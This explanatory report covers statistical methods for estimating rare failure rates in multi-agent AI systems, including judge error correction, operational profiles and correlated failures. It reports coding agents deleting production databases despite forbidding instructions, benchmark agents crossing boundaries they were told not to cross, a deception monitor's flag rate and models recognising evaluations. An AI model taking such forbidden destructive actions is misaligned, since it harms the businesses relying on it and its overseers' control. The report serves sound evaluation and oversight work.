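# Estimating rare failure rates in multi-agent AI systems

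## What is being estimated, and why counting runs is hard

Estimating rare failure rates in a multi-agent AI system, where several language models work together, means estimating how often its runs end in a specified bad outcome that is too infrequent to turn up in ordinary testing. The practice of quantifying rare failures comes from older branches of engineering. The US aviation regulator, for instance, has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites that target and points out that evaluators of AI agents mostly report mean success rates instead. A mean success rate is close to useless here, because an agent that completes 99% of its tasks and causes damage on the other 1% gets the same score as an agent that merely gives up on that 1%.

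### From token probabilities to a rollout

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. From everything written so far, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. With $x$ for the input and $y_\ell$ for the token at position $\ell$, each step is

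$$y_\ell \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1}).$$

Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so two runs on the same input can diverge from the first token at which they differ. The number of possible texts is enormous. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards but has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and therefore about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token outputs. A bad outcome may correspond to a sparse set of such sequences, each very unlikely, and nobody can list them all and add up their probabilities.

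An agent is a language model that acts as well as writes. The model writes a command, software executes it, the result is added to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", and a multi-agent system is several of them working together. In the product that post describes, a lead agent plans the research and assigns searches to subagents. Anthropic's engineers found that runs differ even with identical prompts, and that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably alter the subagents' behaviour. For example, a lead agent might write "remove the stale tables" in one run and "archive the stale tables" in another, which would give its subagents a different task.

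A *rollout* is one complete run of the agent team on one scenario. The *scenario* is the starting task, inputs and environment, before any randomness enters. The *judge* is the program, model or person that decides whether a rollout contains the failure. Anthropic's post *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a rollout a "trial" and the judge a "grader", and uses "task" for something close to a scenario. It also distinguishes what an agent says from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

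### The failure rate and its plain estimate

Let $F$ equal 1 if a rollout contains the failure event and 0 if it does not. The *failure rate* is the probability that $F=1$ for a rollout drawn from a stated distribution of scenarios and randomness. Since $F$ takes only those two values, the probability is also its expectation:

$$p = \Pr(F=1) = 1\cdot p + 0\cdot(1-p) = \mathbb{E}[F].$$

The expectation averages over both scenarios and the random draws within each one. Yang and colleagues hold the input fixed and study only the draws, which isolates the hard part of the problem. A deployed team receives a mixture of inputs, though, so its failure rate is an average of per-scenario failure probabilities, weighted by how often each scenario arises. $p$ can therefore change when the mixture does, even if the models and prompts stay the same.

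*Plain Monte Carlo* estimates $p$ in the obvious way. The evaluator runs the unmodified system $n$ times, on scenarios drawn from the stated distribution, and takes the fraction of rollouts that failed:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i .$$

Over many repeated evaluations, the average of $\hat p$ equals $p$, regardless of how the system works internally. Plain Monte Carlo needs no model weights or token probabilities, so it works equally well on a team of models hosted by four different companies. However, an evaluator needs $1/p$ rollouts on average for each failure seen.

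### A team that maintains a database

In a hypothetical deployment, a team of four agents maintains a company's database. A planner reads each maintenance request and divides it into steps, two workers carry out the steps with database tools, and a reviewer checks their work. The failure event is the irreversible deletion of production data, the live data the business runs on. Each rollout costs $2. The company will tolerate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and plans 50,000 rollouts a month once the team is in service.

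The event is realistic. Rabanser and colleagues describe how a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, said that a coding agent had deleted his production database and its volume-level backups in a single call to the cloud provider, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours. *Cruce de cables* (Wicho, 2026) describes the data loss as temporary, so whether that case counts as "irreversible" depends on the definition. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) covers an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Nobody outside the companies knows how many uneventful runs preceded each deletion, so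 these reports show that the event can happen but can't be used to estimate its rate.

The price is also realistic, at least in order of magnitude. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent rollouts across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or about $1.84 each. A multi-agent system may well cost more than a single agent on the same model. In Anthropic's data, single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as a chat.

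Now suppose the team fails at exactly the tolerated rate. In a month of deployment the company should expect

$$50{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 5$$

irreversible deletions. If rollouts fail independently of one another, the chance of at least one in the month is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{50{,}000} \approx 0.993,$$

or 99.3%. A rate that sounds strict turns out to be rather lenient at this volume. A company willing to put up with one such deletion a year would have to demand a rate of 1 in 600,000.

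The five expected deletions follow from the rate and the volume alone, but the 99.3% also assumes that failures are independent. A shared cause, such as a faulty prompt sent to all four agents, would concentrate the deletions in fewer months without changing the long-run average. Differences in failure probability between scenarios are less of a concern for this calculation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability of at least one failure across $n$ inputs with failure probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ as $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. When the $p_i$ average to $p$ and the draws are independent, this is at least $1-(1-p)^n$, so uneven probabilities within a fixed set of inputs cannot make a failure-free month more likely.

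Before launch, the company tests the team on 1,000 rollouts, which costs 2,000 dollars. If the true failure rate equals the tolerated rate, the test has a $(1-0.0001)^{1{,}000}\approx 0.905$ chance of showing no failures, which gives $\hat p = 0$. In the other 10% of cases, at least one rollout fails and $\hat p$ is 1 in 1,000 or higher, at least ten times the true rate. The estimator is correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but the company will run it only once, and no single result can be close to the true rate.

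A clean test also does a poor job of separating a good team from a bad one:

| True failure rate | Deletions expected per month | Chance of at least one in a month | Chance that 1,000 test rollouts show none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 (tolerated) | 5 | 99.3% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 99% |

A team that would destroy data fifty times a month, ten times the rate the company will accept, passes the test with no failures more than a third of the time. The test can barely distinguish a team that fails at the accepted rate from one that fails a tenth as often.

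Jones and colleagues make the same point about language models in general. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so a test can miss failures simply because it is too small, even if its inputs perfectly resemble real use. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) put it more bluntly in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*: "zero is not a rate". Their test case is a small model fine-tuned to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking timing information. It fails when it writes an ordinary equality test instead. Two thousand rollouts of either this model or the one it was fine-tuned from typically show no failures, and telling their failure rates apart took a few hundred thousand rollouts. Each of those rollouts was a single line of code. At the database team's prices, 200,000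 rollouts would cost 400,000 dollars, four times the deployment's monthly bill.

Laboratories nonetheless mostly count failures, and sometimes that is enough. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's check of its o1 model, in which a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 prompts, or about 170 cases, which is plenty to estimate a rate. They also cite an evaluation of 2,800 rollouts that found no instance of the misbehaviour in question. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, an evaluation of that size would still find no cases about three times in four. For a fixed relative precision, the number of rollouts needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so a failure that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many rollouts.

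### Finding a failure and measuring its frequency

Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. It can find failures that a thousand ordinary rollouts miss, because the searchers target difficult cases. However, Yang and colleagues stress that finding an example of a failure does not establish how often it occurs.

Suppose a red team writes a maintenance request in which the test database and the production database have nearly the same name, and the agents delete production data in 3 of 20 rollouts. The estimated failure rate on that scenario is 15%, but how much it adds to the overall failure rate depends on how common such requests are. If they make up 1 in 10,000 of the real workload, they add about 1.5 in 100,000, which is well below the tolerated rate. If they make up 1 in 100, they add 1.5 in 1,000, which is 15 times the tolerated rate. Finding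 out how common they are requires data on the real workload, which the red team's rollouts don't provide.

An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests viewing a red team as a random process that produces inputs, with some probability of producing a catastrophic one. A red team that finds no such input may have had only a small chance of finding one. On this view, its result is another zero count, under a scenario distribution that nobody has specified.

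Anthropic's open-source tool Petri explores a model's behaviour across many simulated conversations to find new kinds of misbehaviour. Bloom, another of its open-source tools, takes one behaviour and generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs. Bloom designs these scenarios to elicit the behaviour, and its published benchmark suites contain 100 rollouts each, so the measured rates are useful for comparing models but not for predicting how many incidents an operator will see each month.

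OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) aims to estimate that last quantity. The method takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the candidate model write a new one, so the inputs closely match real use. OpenAI still does not expect it to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The company notes that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to show up in a million-sample run. As in the database team's test, the expected count is 0.1 and the chance of seeing no failures is about 90%. OpenAI therefore keeps red teaming and targeted analysis of rare risks alongside the simulation.

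An evaluator needs both to find failures and to estimate how often they occur. Somebody has to discover a failure before anyone can define it precisely enough to count, and a concrete example shows engineers what to repair. The rate then determines whether the risk that remains after the repair is tolerable and how much human oversight is worth paying for. But if people will deliberately search for requests that make the agents delete data, even a precise estimate of the ordinary rate is the wrong number to use, because the workload after launch will differ from the one the evaluator sampled. The strength of the attackers then matters more than the average over honest users.

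### The order of work

The evaluator first specifies the failure event, the distribution of scenarios and the judge, because a vague definition can shift the count by more than any statistical refinement can correct. They then work out which parts of a rollout vary, which of those they can hold fixed or record, and whether repeated rollouts are independent. After that, they run as many plain rollouts as the budget allows and count the failures.

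If counting runs still can't measure a rate as low as the tolerated one, faster estimators may help. Importance sampling makes the system fail more often, then corrects the estimate for that change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimates of probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Splitting concentrates effort on unfinished runs that seem more likely to end in failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a method of this kind to partial model outputs. Extrapolation measures the failure rate where failures are common and extends the trend to where they are rare. All three methods require either more access to the system than counting does or stronger assumptions about it.

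Even when the tolerated failure rate is too low to measure by counting, a first batch of plain rollouts is worth running if somebody reads the logs. Kapoor and colleagues found data leakage in one of their agent set-ups through log analysis, but they had already paid for a costly set of runs with it and had to discard the results.

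## Defining the failure, the scenarios and the judge

Two engineers reading the same log could disagree about whether an "irreversible deletion of production data" happened. An agent might delete a table that somebody later restores from a backup, or set a retention rule that erases records the following night, after the rollout has ended. The evaluator has to decide how to count such cases before counting starts, because anyone who decides while reading the results can push the count in whichever direction they prefer.

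A workable definition for the database team would be that a rollout fails if, within 24 hours of its start, at least one production record that the request did not ask the team to remove is missing from the live database and every backup. Because the time horizon is 24 hours, the evaluator must keep the test environment running after the agents stop. A program can check most of this by comparing the data before and after, but deciding which records the request asked the team to remove requires interpretation.

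### What counts as one failure

The rate also needs a unit. Suppose an average rollout takes two agent-hours, half an hour for each of the four agents. One failure per 10,000 rollouts is the same as one per 20,000 agent-hours. If a new planner prompt doubles the length of every rollout and the number of deletions stays the same, the hourly rate halves even though the company loses just as much data. Hourly rates suit agents that run continuously, such as one that watches a server. The database team answers separate requests, so the company should count failures per rollout.

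A yes-or-no label per rollout doesn't distinguish losing one record from losing the whole database. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) accept this limitation in *ScopeBench*. They gave agents 30 security tasks in which the goal was to find a secret code, but the agents could only reach it by crossing a boundary that the instructions told them not to cross. A program counted a violation whenever an agent submitted the code. It found violations in 227 of 1,440 rollouts, and a model judge flagged 331 more. In 46 of those 331, the agent obtained the code but never submitted it. In the other 285, it crossed the boundary without getting the code, sometimes because the system blocked the attempt.

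Caldwell and colleagues count blocked attempts as violations, which fits their question, whether agents respect limits. The database company is asking about lost data, so it should record blocked deletions separately, as near misses. If permissions stop nine attempts in ten, near misses are nine times as common as deletions and will show up much earlier in testing. Near misses also indicate what would happen if somebody loosened the permissions.

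### Three quantities that share a name

People use "failure rate" for at least three different quantities, which can differ widely for the same team of agents. One is the rate for a fixed scenario, such as the 15% on the red team's request with two nearly identical database names. Another is the average over all the scenarios the agents meet, which may still be 1 in 10,000. A third is the chance of at least one failure in a month, which is then 99.3%.

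The failure rate for a fixed scenario can also change greatly with its wording. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes an experiment in which a model reworded 309 harmful queries, 25 times each, without trying to trick the system under test. For one query to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An evaluator who runs a single maintenance request 10,000 times therefore learns little beyond the failure rate for that wording. The discussion of sample size later in this report covers how to divide a budget between new scenarios and repeats.

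The monthly chance depends on both the average and how uncertain it is. Suppose the company thinks the team's true rate is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 10,000. The expected rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a month without deletions is now about 50% instead of 0.7%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this uncertainty by averaging $(1-p)^N$, the chance of $N$ runs without a failure, over the assessor's uncertainty about $p$. Forecasting whether a future scenario will have a far higher rate than any in the test set requires extrapolation, a separate method.

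### The operational profile

Software reliability engineers call the distribution of demands that a system meets in use its *operational profile*. If scenarios fall into $K$ types, with type $k$ making up a share $w_k$ of the work and failing at rate $p_k$, the overall rate is

$$p = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k .$$

Suppose the database team's work has three types, with these rates and shares:

| Scenario type | Failures per 100,000 rollouts | Share in an ordinary month | Share at quarter-end | Share in a test suite |
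|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine upkeep | 1 | 80% | 65% | one third |
| Changes to table structure | 8 | 15% | 15% | one third |
| Bulk clean-up | 160 | 5% | 20% | one third |
| Overall rate per 100,000 | | 10 | 34 | 56 |

The ordinary month gives $0.80\times1 + 0.15\times8 + 0.05\times160 = 10$ failures per 100,000, which is the tolerated rate. At quarter-end the same agents fail at more than three times that rate because the company asks for more clean-ups. The test suite, with equal numbers of each type, overstates the ordinary rate by a factor of 5.6. This design is still sensible if the evaluator then weights each type's rate by its real share, because it puts more rollouts where the failures are.

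The shares are estimated from limited data. Given a log of $M$ requests, $m_k$ of them of type $k$, Tunctürk and colleagues put the expected share between $m_k/(M+a)$ and $(m_k+a)/(M+a)$, where $a$ is the weight given to prior assumptions. If the company has logged 2,000 requests and none involved nearly identical database names, then with $a=2$ the upper value is $2/2{,}002$, or about 0.1%. At that share, if such requests fail 15% of the time, they would add about 1.5 failures per 10,000 rollouts, which is more than the whole tolerated rate.

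Realistic inputs improve forecasts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind OpenAI's deployment simulation, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half between releases. Replaying ordinary traffic predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. An evaluator without access to production logs can use public conversations instead, though the forecasts are less accurate. OpenAI reports an average error of 2.44-fold with a public chat dataset, against 1.75-fold with its own recent traffic.

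The database team's test has to resemble production in its tools, permissions and data as well as its requests. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the production one, and estimate that with a perfect environment the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Agents might also realise they are in a test if the "production" database has only six rows. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly 100% of traditional test sets.

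### What judge errors do to a rare rate

Suppose the company uses a model judge, because somebody has to interpret what each request asked for. Its *sensitivity* $s$ is the probability that it flags a rollout that contains the failure. Its *false-positive rate* $f$ is the probability that it flags a rollout that doesn't. A share $p$ of rollouts fail and the judge flags a fraction $s$ of those. The remaining $1-p$ do not fail and it flags a fraction $f$ of them. The flagged rate $q$ is therefore

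$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p,$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The correction works only if the judge is better than chance ($s>f$).

When failures are rare, a judge with a false-positive rate of only 1 in 1,000 can still produce mostly false alarms. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, about 3 of 30,000 rollouts fail. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 flags 2.7 of those on average, but it also flags about 30 of the 29,997 that did not fail. Only about 3 of the roughly 33 flags are real, and the flagged rate is about eleven times the true rate.

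In principle the formula recovers the true rate from the flagged rate, but the number of flags varies between evaluations with a standard deviation of about 5.7. About three times in ten, there will be fewer than 30 flags and the corrected failure rate will be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero, which is reasonable as arithmetic but is not evidence that failures are absent. Even with $s$ and $f$ known exactly, the standard error is 2.1 in 10,000, compared with 0.6 in 10,000 for a perfect judge. Matching the perfect judge's standard error would take more than 13 times as many rollouts.

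And nobody knows $s$ and $f$ exactly. Lee and colleagues give a variance formula that includes this uncertainty. Written for failures, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-f)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of rollouts judged, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and failed rollouts that people have checked in order to measure the judge. When $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the factor $p^2$ all but removes the last term, and the uncertainty about $f$ takes over. With 1,000 checked harmless rollouts, that term alone gives a standard error of about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the rate the company wants to measure. Bringing it down to half the tolerated rate would take roughly 500,000 checked rollouts.

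The correction works much better when failures are common. Caldwell and colleagues use it to revise one model's violation rate from 30.0% to 22.6%. Their judge wrongly flagged 9.5% of harmless rollouts, which is tolerable when violations are that common. At the same error rate, it would wrongly flag about 2,850 rollouts in the database evaluation, compared with three real failures.

A judge's error rates in one setting may not hold in another. The same ScopeBench judge wrongly flagged 34.6% of harmless rollouts in an earlier calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested a judge on biology answers from two models and found that $s-f$ was 0.09 for one and 0.38 for the other. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies every error about elevenfold. If the company changes the model behind its workers, it should measure the judge's error rates again.

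Published error rates also need careful reading, because many benchmarks treat success as the "positive" result. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng et al., 2026) describes its judge as conservative, with a false-positive rate of 3.6% (it passed 2 of 56 failed rollouts). The judge also marked 12 of 44 successful rollouts as failures. With failure as the positive result, as in this report, its sensitivity is 96% and its false-positive rate is 27%.

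### Reviewing flags and looking for misses

Thirty-three flags are few enough for a person to read. In a two-stage review, the judge screens every rollout and a person checks each flag. If the person is reliable, this removes the false alarms, so the evaluator no longer needs to know $f$. The rate of confirmed failures estimates $s\,p$, and dividing it by the sensitivity $s$ gives an estimate of $p$. The standard error falls to about 0.6 in 10,000, nearly as low as with a perfect judge. For rare failures, checking flags is a far better use of reviewers' time than measuring the false-positive rate.

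Two-stage review does nothing about missed failures, since reviewers never see them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an extreme case from a company's food-ordering agent. The automated gate flagged none of 100 conversations, while people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. Neither a two-stage review nor the correction formula would have had any flags to work with. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so all 220 passed. An evaluator should test the whole path from the rollout to the final count, including the software that turns a judge's comment into a flag.

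One way to look for misses is to read a random sample of unflagged rollouts. Caldwell and colleagues had an expert label 50 flagged and 50 unflagged rollouts without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert confirmed 36 of the flagged ones and found no violations among the unflagged, so the measured sensitivity was 36 out of 36. But finding none in 50 is compatible with a violation in about 6% of unflagged rollouts, and because unflagged rollouts far outnumbered flagged ones, the true sensitivity could be close to 80%. The method fails altogether for the database team, because 1,000 unflagged rollouts would contain only 0.1 deletions on average even if the judge missed every deletion.

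The evaluator therefore has to make failures on purpose. They can edit a deletion into the log and final state of an ordinary rollout, instruct an agent in a sandbox to delete data, or reuse the red team's three real failures. ScopeBench requires each contributed task to include one known violation and one known harmless run, which the maintainers replay to check the scoring program. If the judge flags 45 of 50 planted deletions, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%.

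That interval accounts for random error but not for how the calibration cases were chosen. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) recommends the correction only where the calibration cases represent the target. Planted failures may not, because they include only the kinds the evaluator thought of. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge was better at detecting faults visible in one message, such as a reply in the wrong language, than faults that depend on earlier turns, such as a wrong shopping cart. Suppose the database judge flags 90% of deletions by direct command but 30% of those caused by a retention rule. If real failures are split evenly between the two, its sensitivity is 60%, and three confirmed failures imply five real ones. Planting several kinds of failure and reporting the sensitivity for each helps, but the calibration cases will still lack any kind that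 nobody imagined.

### Judge noise and rollout noise

A model judge can also give different verdicts on the same rollout. To separate this noise from variation in the agents, an evaluator judges a fixed set of rollouts several times, then repeats the rollouts. Ma and colleagues did both three times for two models. When they repeated only the judging, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points for one model and 0.79 for the other. When they repeated the rollouts, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70. Repeating the rollouts should produce at least as much variation as repeating the judging, because the results also include the judge's noise. The second model's results show less, which mainly indicates that three repeats are too few to separate the two sources.

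*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) reports a clearer difference, with the variance from generating new responses 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from re-running the judges, so extra money was better spent on new responses. By contrast, scoring was the main obstacle to reproducible results for one of two models in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which evaluates a judge that clicks through generated web pages. All of these measurements concern average scores, and none was made on failures as rare as 1 in 10,000.

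Running the same judge repeatedly reveals only its random errors. *CyclicJudge* (2026) finds that systematic differences between judges account for more of the variance in benchmark scores than random noise does. Ma and colleagues' results fit this finding. Their highest-scoring agent succeeded in 48.8% of rollouts according to one judge and 58.5% according to another, a gap about ten times the standard deviation from re-running a judge. If the database judge consistently overlooks retention rules, running it five times on every rollout won't reveal the error, but a different judge or a human reader might notice it.

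## How interaction between agents changes the failure rate and the spread of outcomes

Four agents make many more random choices than one, and each agent reacts to what the others have written. But when a judge scores failure as yes or no, this interaction doesn't necessarily raise the variance of outcomes, make dangerous events rare, or mean that a team needs more test rollouts than a single agent.

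### A yes-or-no event has a fixed variance

Since $F$ is either 0 or 1, $F^2 = F$, and

$$\operatorname{Var}(F) = \mathbb{E}[F^2] - (\mathbb{E}[F])^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The number of agents, messages and random draws doesn't appear. They can only change where the variance comes from. Let $P$ be the probability of failure given the scenario and the planner's instructions. The variance then splits into a part from everything that happens afterwards and a part from the scenario and the instructions:

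$$\operatorname{Var}(F) = \mathbb{E}[P(1-P)] + \operatorname{Var}(P) = (p - \mathbb{E}[P^2]) + (\mathbb{E}[P^2] - p^2) = p(1-p).$$

A more erratic planner increases $\operatorname{Var}(P)$, but if $p$ stays the same, the other term shrinks by exactly as much.

If $n$ independent rollouts each fail with a small probability $p$, the fraction that fail estimates $p$ with a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{np}$. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a million rollouts give a relative error of 10%, whether a rollout involves one agent or forty. With importance sampling, the error does depend on the number of agents, because the weights vary more as that number grows. The variance of a single rollout's outcome (fail or not) is $p(1-p)$, which rises with $p$ below $p = 1/2$, so an interaction that raised this variance for a rare failure would also make the failure more common.

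Interaction can also change $p$, the harm a failure does, the dependence between agents, and the number of tokens a rollout uses. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four team designs across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The teams used more tokens than single agents, from 58% more when agents worked separately to 515% more when they had both a coordinator and direct messages between agents. At 515%, a fixed token budget allows about a sixth as many rollouts.

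### The size of the harm can vary enormously

Suppose the database company wants to estimate the average number of records lost per rollout, as well as the failure rate. Let $H$ be the number lost when a rollout fails. For small $p$, estimating the average loss takes $\mathbb{E}[H^2]/(\mathbb{E}[H])^2$ times as many rollouts as estimating the failure rate to the same relative error. If 90% of deletions lose 1,000 records and 10% lose a million, that ratio is 9.8. A planner that passes one wrong table name to both workers could make the million-record losses more common without changing how often deletions happen.

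Outcomes can vary widely when agents react to one another. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), four agents ran the companies in a supply chain (a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier). The main measure was the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. Amar reran some games with the same prompts, settings and customer orders, so that only the model's sampling could differ. In one game with a fire at the supplier's plant, the factory's ratio was 6.9 in the first run and 113.4 in the second. In another game, the supplier's ratio went from 8.0 to 134.2. Judging by the second set of runs alone, the fire seems to multiply the factory's ratio by about six. The first set shows almost no effect, although its games without a fire included some failed calls.

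Each ratio rests on only twelve orders, so some of this spread comes from the measure. The game's rules require a company to fill at least 90% of the units its customers order, and retail customers received at least 94% in every game. An evaluator who defined failure as falling below 90% for those customers would have recorded no failures in any game, calm or chaotic, so the spread in ratios does not reflect a spread in failures.

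*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) studied committees of five agents that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds. In every round, each agent divided its support among three options. The researchers averaged these preferences within each committee, computed the mean distance $D(t)$ between runs at round $t$, and fitted a straight line to $\log D(t)$ over rounds 3 to 20. A positive slope means that the distance between runs grows exponentially.

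They first removed all randomness from the execution by using a small open model on a single graphics processor, so exact reruns were identical. But when they gave the committee 20 versions of the same scenario that differed only in wording or formatting, the discussions diverged and often ended in different recommendations. The recommendations often varied less between versions when the agents answered once without discussion, so discussion seems to have amplified differences that were already there.

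Runs of commercial models accessed over the internet diverged even with identical inputs at temperature 0, where a model is supposed to pick its most probable token every time. Server-side nondeterminism, which the next section explains, can cause this. On one health-policy scenario, the slope was 0.0221 for five copies of a model without assigned roles, which corresponds to 1.5-fold growth in the distance between runs from round 3 to round 20. It was 0.0541 (2.5-fold growth) for copies with roles and 0.0947 (5-fold) for a mixture of models without roles. Mixing models and assigning roles together gave 0.0519, so the two effects don't add up. The slope fell in all four scenarios where Shimao and colleagues cut the agents' memory from 15 earlier arguments to 3, which suggests that rereading old arguments is one way that small differences grow.

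These results don't measure a failure rate, since a committee that makes the same terrible recommendation every time has no divergence. The deterministic runs do show that an evaluator can't get rid of the variation by fixing the random seed. A team that never deletes data when a request is worded one way might delete it when the wording changes, and the company's users will use both wordings.

### Any agent, all agents, and a shared cause

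Suppose each of the team's four agents fails in 1 of 1,000 rollouts. The team's failure rate depends on how many agents have to fail for the team to fail, and on whether they fail in the same rollouts.

If any one failure is enough to cause the harm, and the agents fail independently, the rate is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^4 \approx 0.003994,$$

or about 4 in 1,000. If all four must fail, it is $0.001^4 = 10^{-12}$. At 50,000 rollouts a month, the company would then expect one deletion in about 1.7 million years.

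Now suppose that 5% of each agent's failures come from a cause that makes all four fail at once, such as a faulty shared prompt. This is a common-cause failure, and reliability engineers call the calculation a beta-factor model. The shared cause strikes in $0.05 \times 0.001 = 0.00005$ of rollouts, and the remaining failures are independent at about 0.00095 per agent. The probability that all four fail is

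$$0.00005 + (1-0.00005)\times 0.00095^4 \approx 0.00005,$$

or 5 in 100,000. The independent term is now so small that it makes no difference.

| What causes the harm | Independent failures | 5% of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one agent fails | 4.0 in 1,000 | 3.8 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All four agents fail | 1 in 10^12 | 5 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Wrongly assuming independence overstates the rate by at most a factor of four in the top row. In the bottom row, it understates the rate by a factor of 50 million when 5% of failures are shared. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) proves more generally that errors that tend to occur together reduce the harm when any single error is enough to cause it, and increase the harm when only a combination of errors does.

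An evaluator also has to estimate the 5% common-cause share. At that share, it would take 20,000 rollouts on average to see all four agents fail together once. Measuring the share therefore takes about as many rollouts as measuring the team's failure rate, so the formula doesn't save much whole-team testing.

### How often agents fail together

Agents can fail together more often than their overall failure rates suggest, even without a shared fault. Suppose each of four agents fails independently in 10% of rollouts on a difficult 1% of requests, and never on the rest. Each agent's overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The probability that all four fail is $0.01 \times 0.1^4$, or 1 in a million, which is a million times the product of their overall rates.

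Language models find the same cases difficult. Beaumaster and Schrater had models read the opening of a game of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and infer which signalling convention each player was using. When the models had evidence to go on, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11%. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were all wrong in 16% of cases, and three copies of Opus 5.5 in 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, these rates would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but its three copies were all wrong more than half as often.

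When one copy of Opus 5.5 was wrong, three other copies were also wrong in 78% of cases. If the same were true of the database agents' failures, all four would fail together in about 8 of 10,000 rollouts, eight times the tolerated rate. Nobody knows whether the 78% figure applies to failures as rare as 1 in 1,000, or to a team whose agents do different jobs.

Using different models somewhat reduces how often all the agents fail together. In teams drawn from four different Claude models, every member was wrong in 7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for copies of Opus 5.5, although the mixed teams were less accurate on average. Models from different vendors do not necessarily make independent errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes organisational and architectural labels as weak proxies for independence. In *Design and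 Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the errors of three models from different developers had pairwise correlations of 0.53 to 0.69.

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the agents are wrong together. For example, if three agents are each wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, their pairwise correlations are the same as those of independent agents, which would all be wrong an eighth of the time. But the three agents are never all wrong if the number of wrong agents is always zero or two, and they are all wrong a quarter of the time if that number is always one or three.

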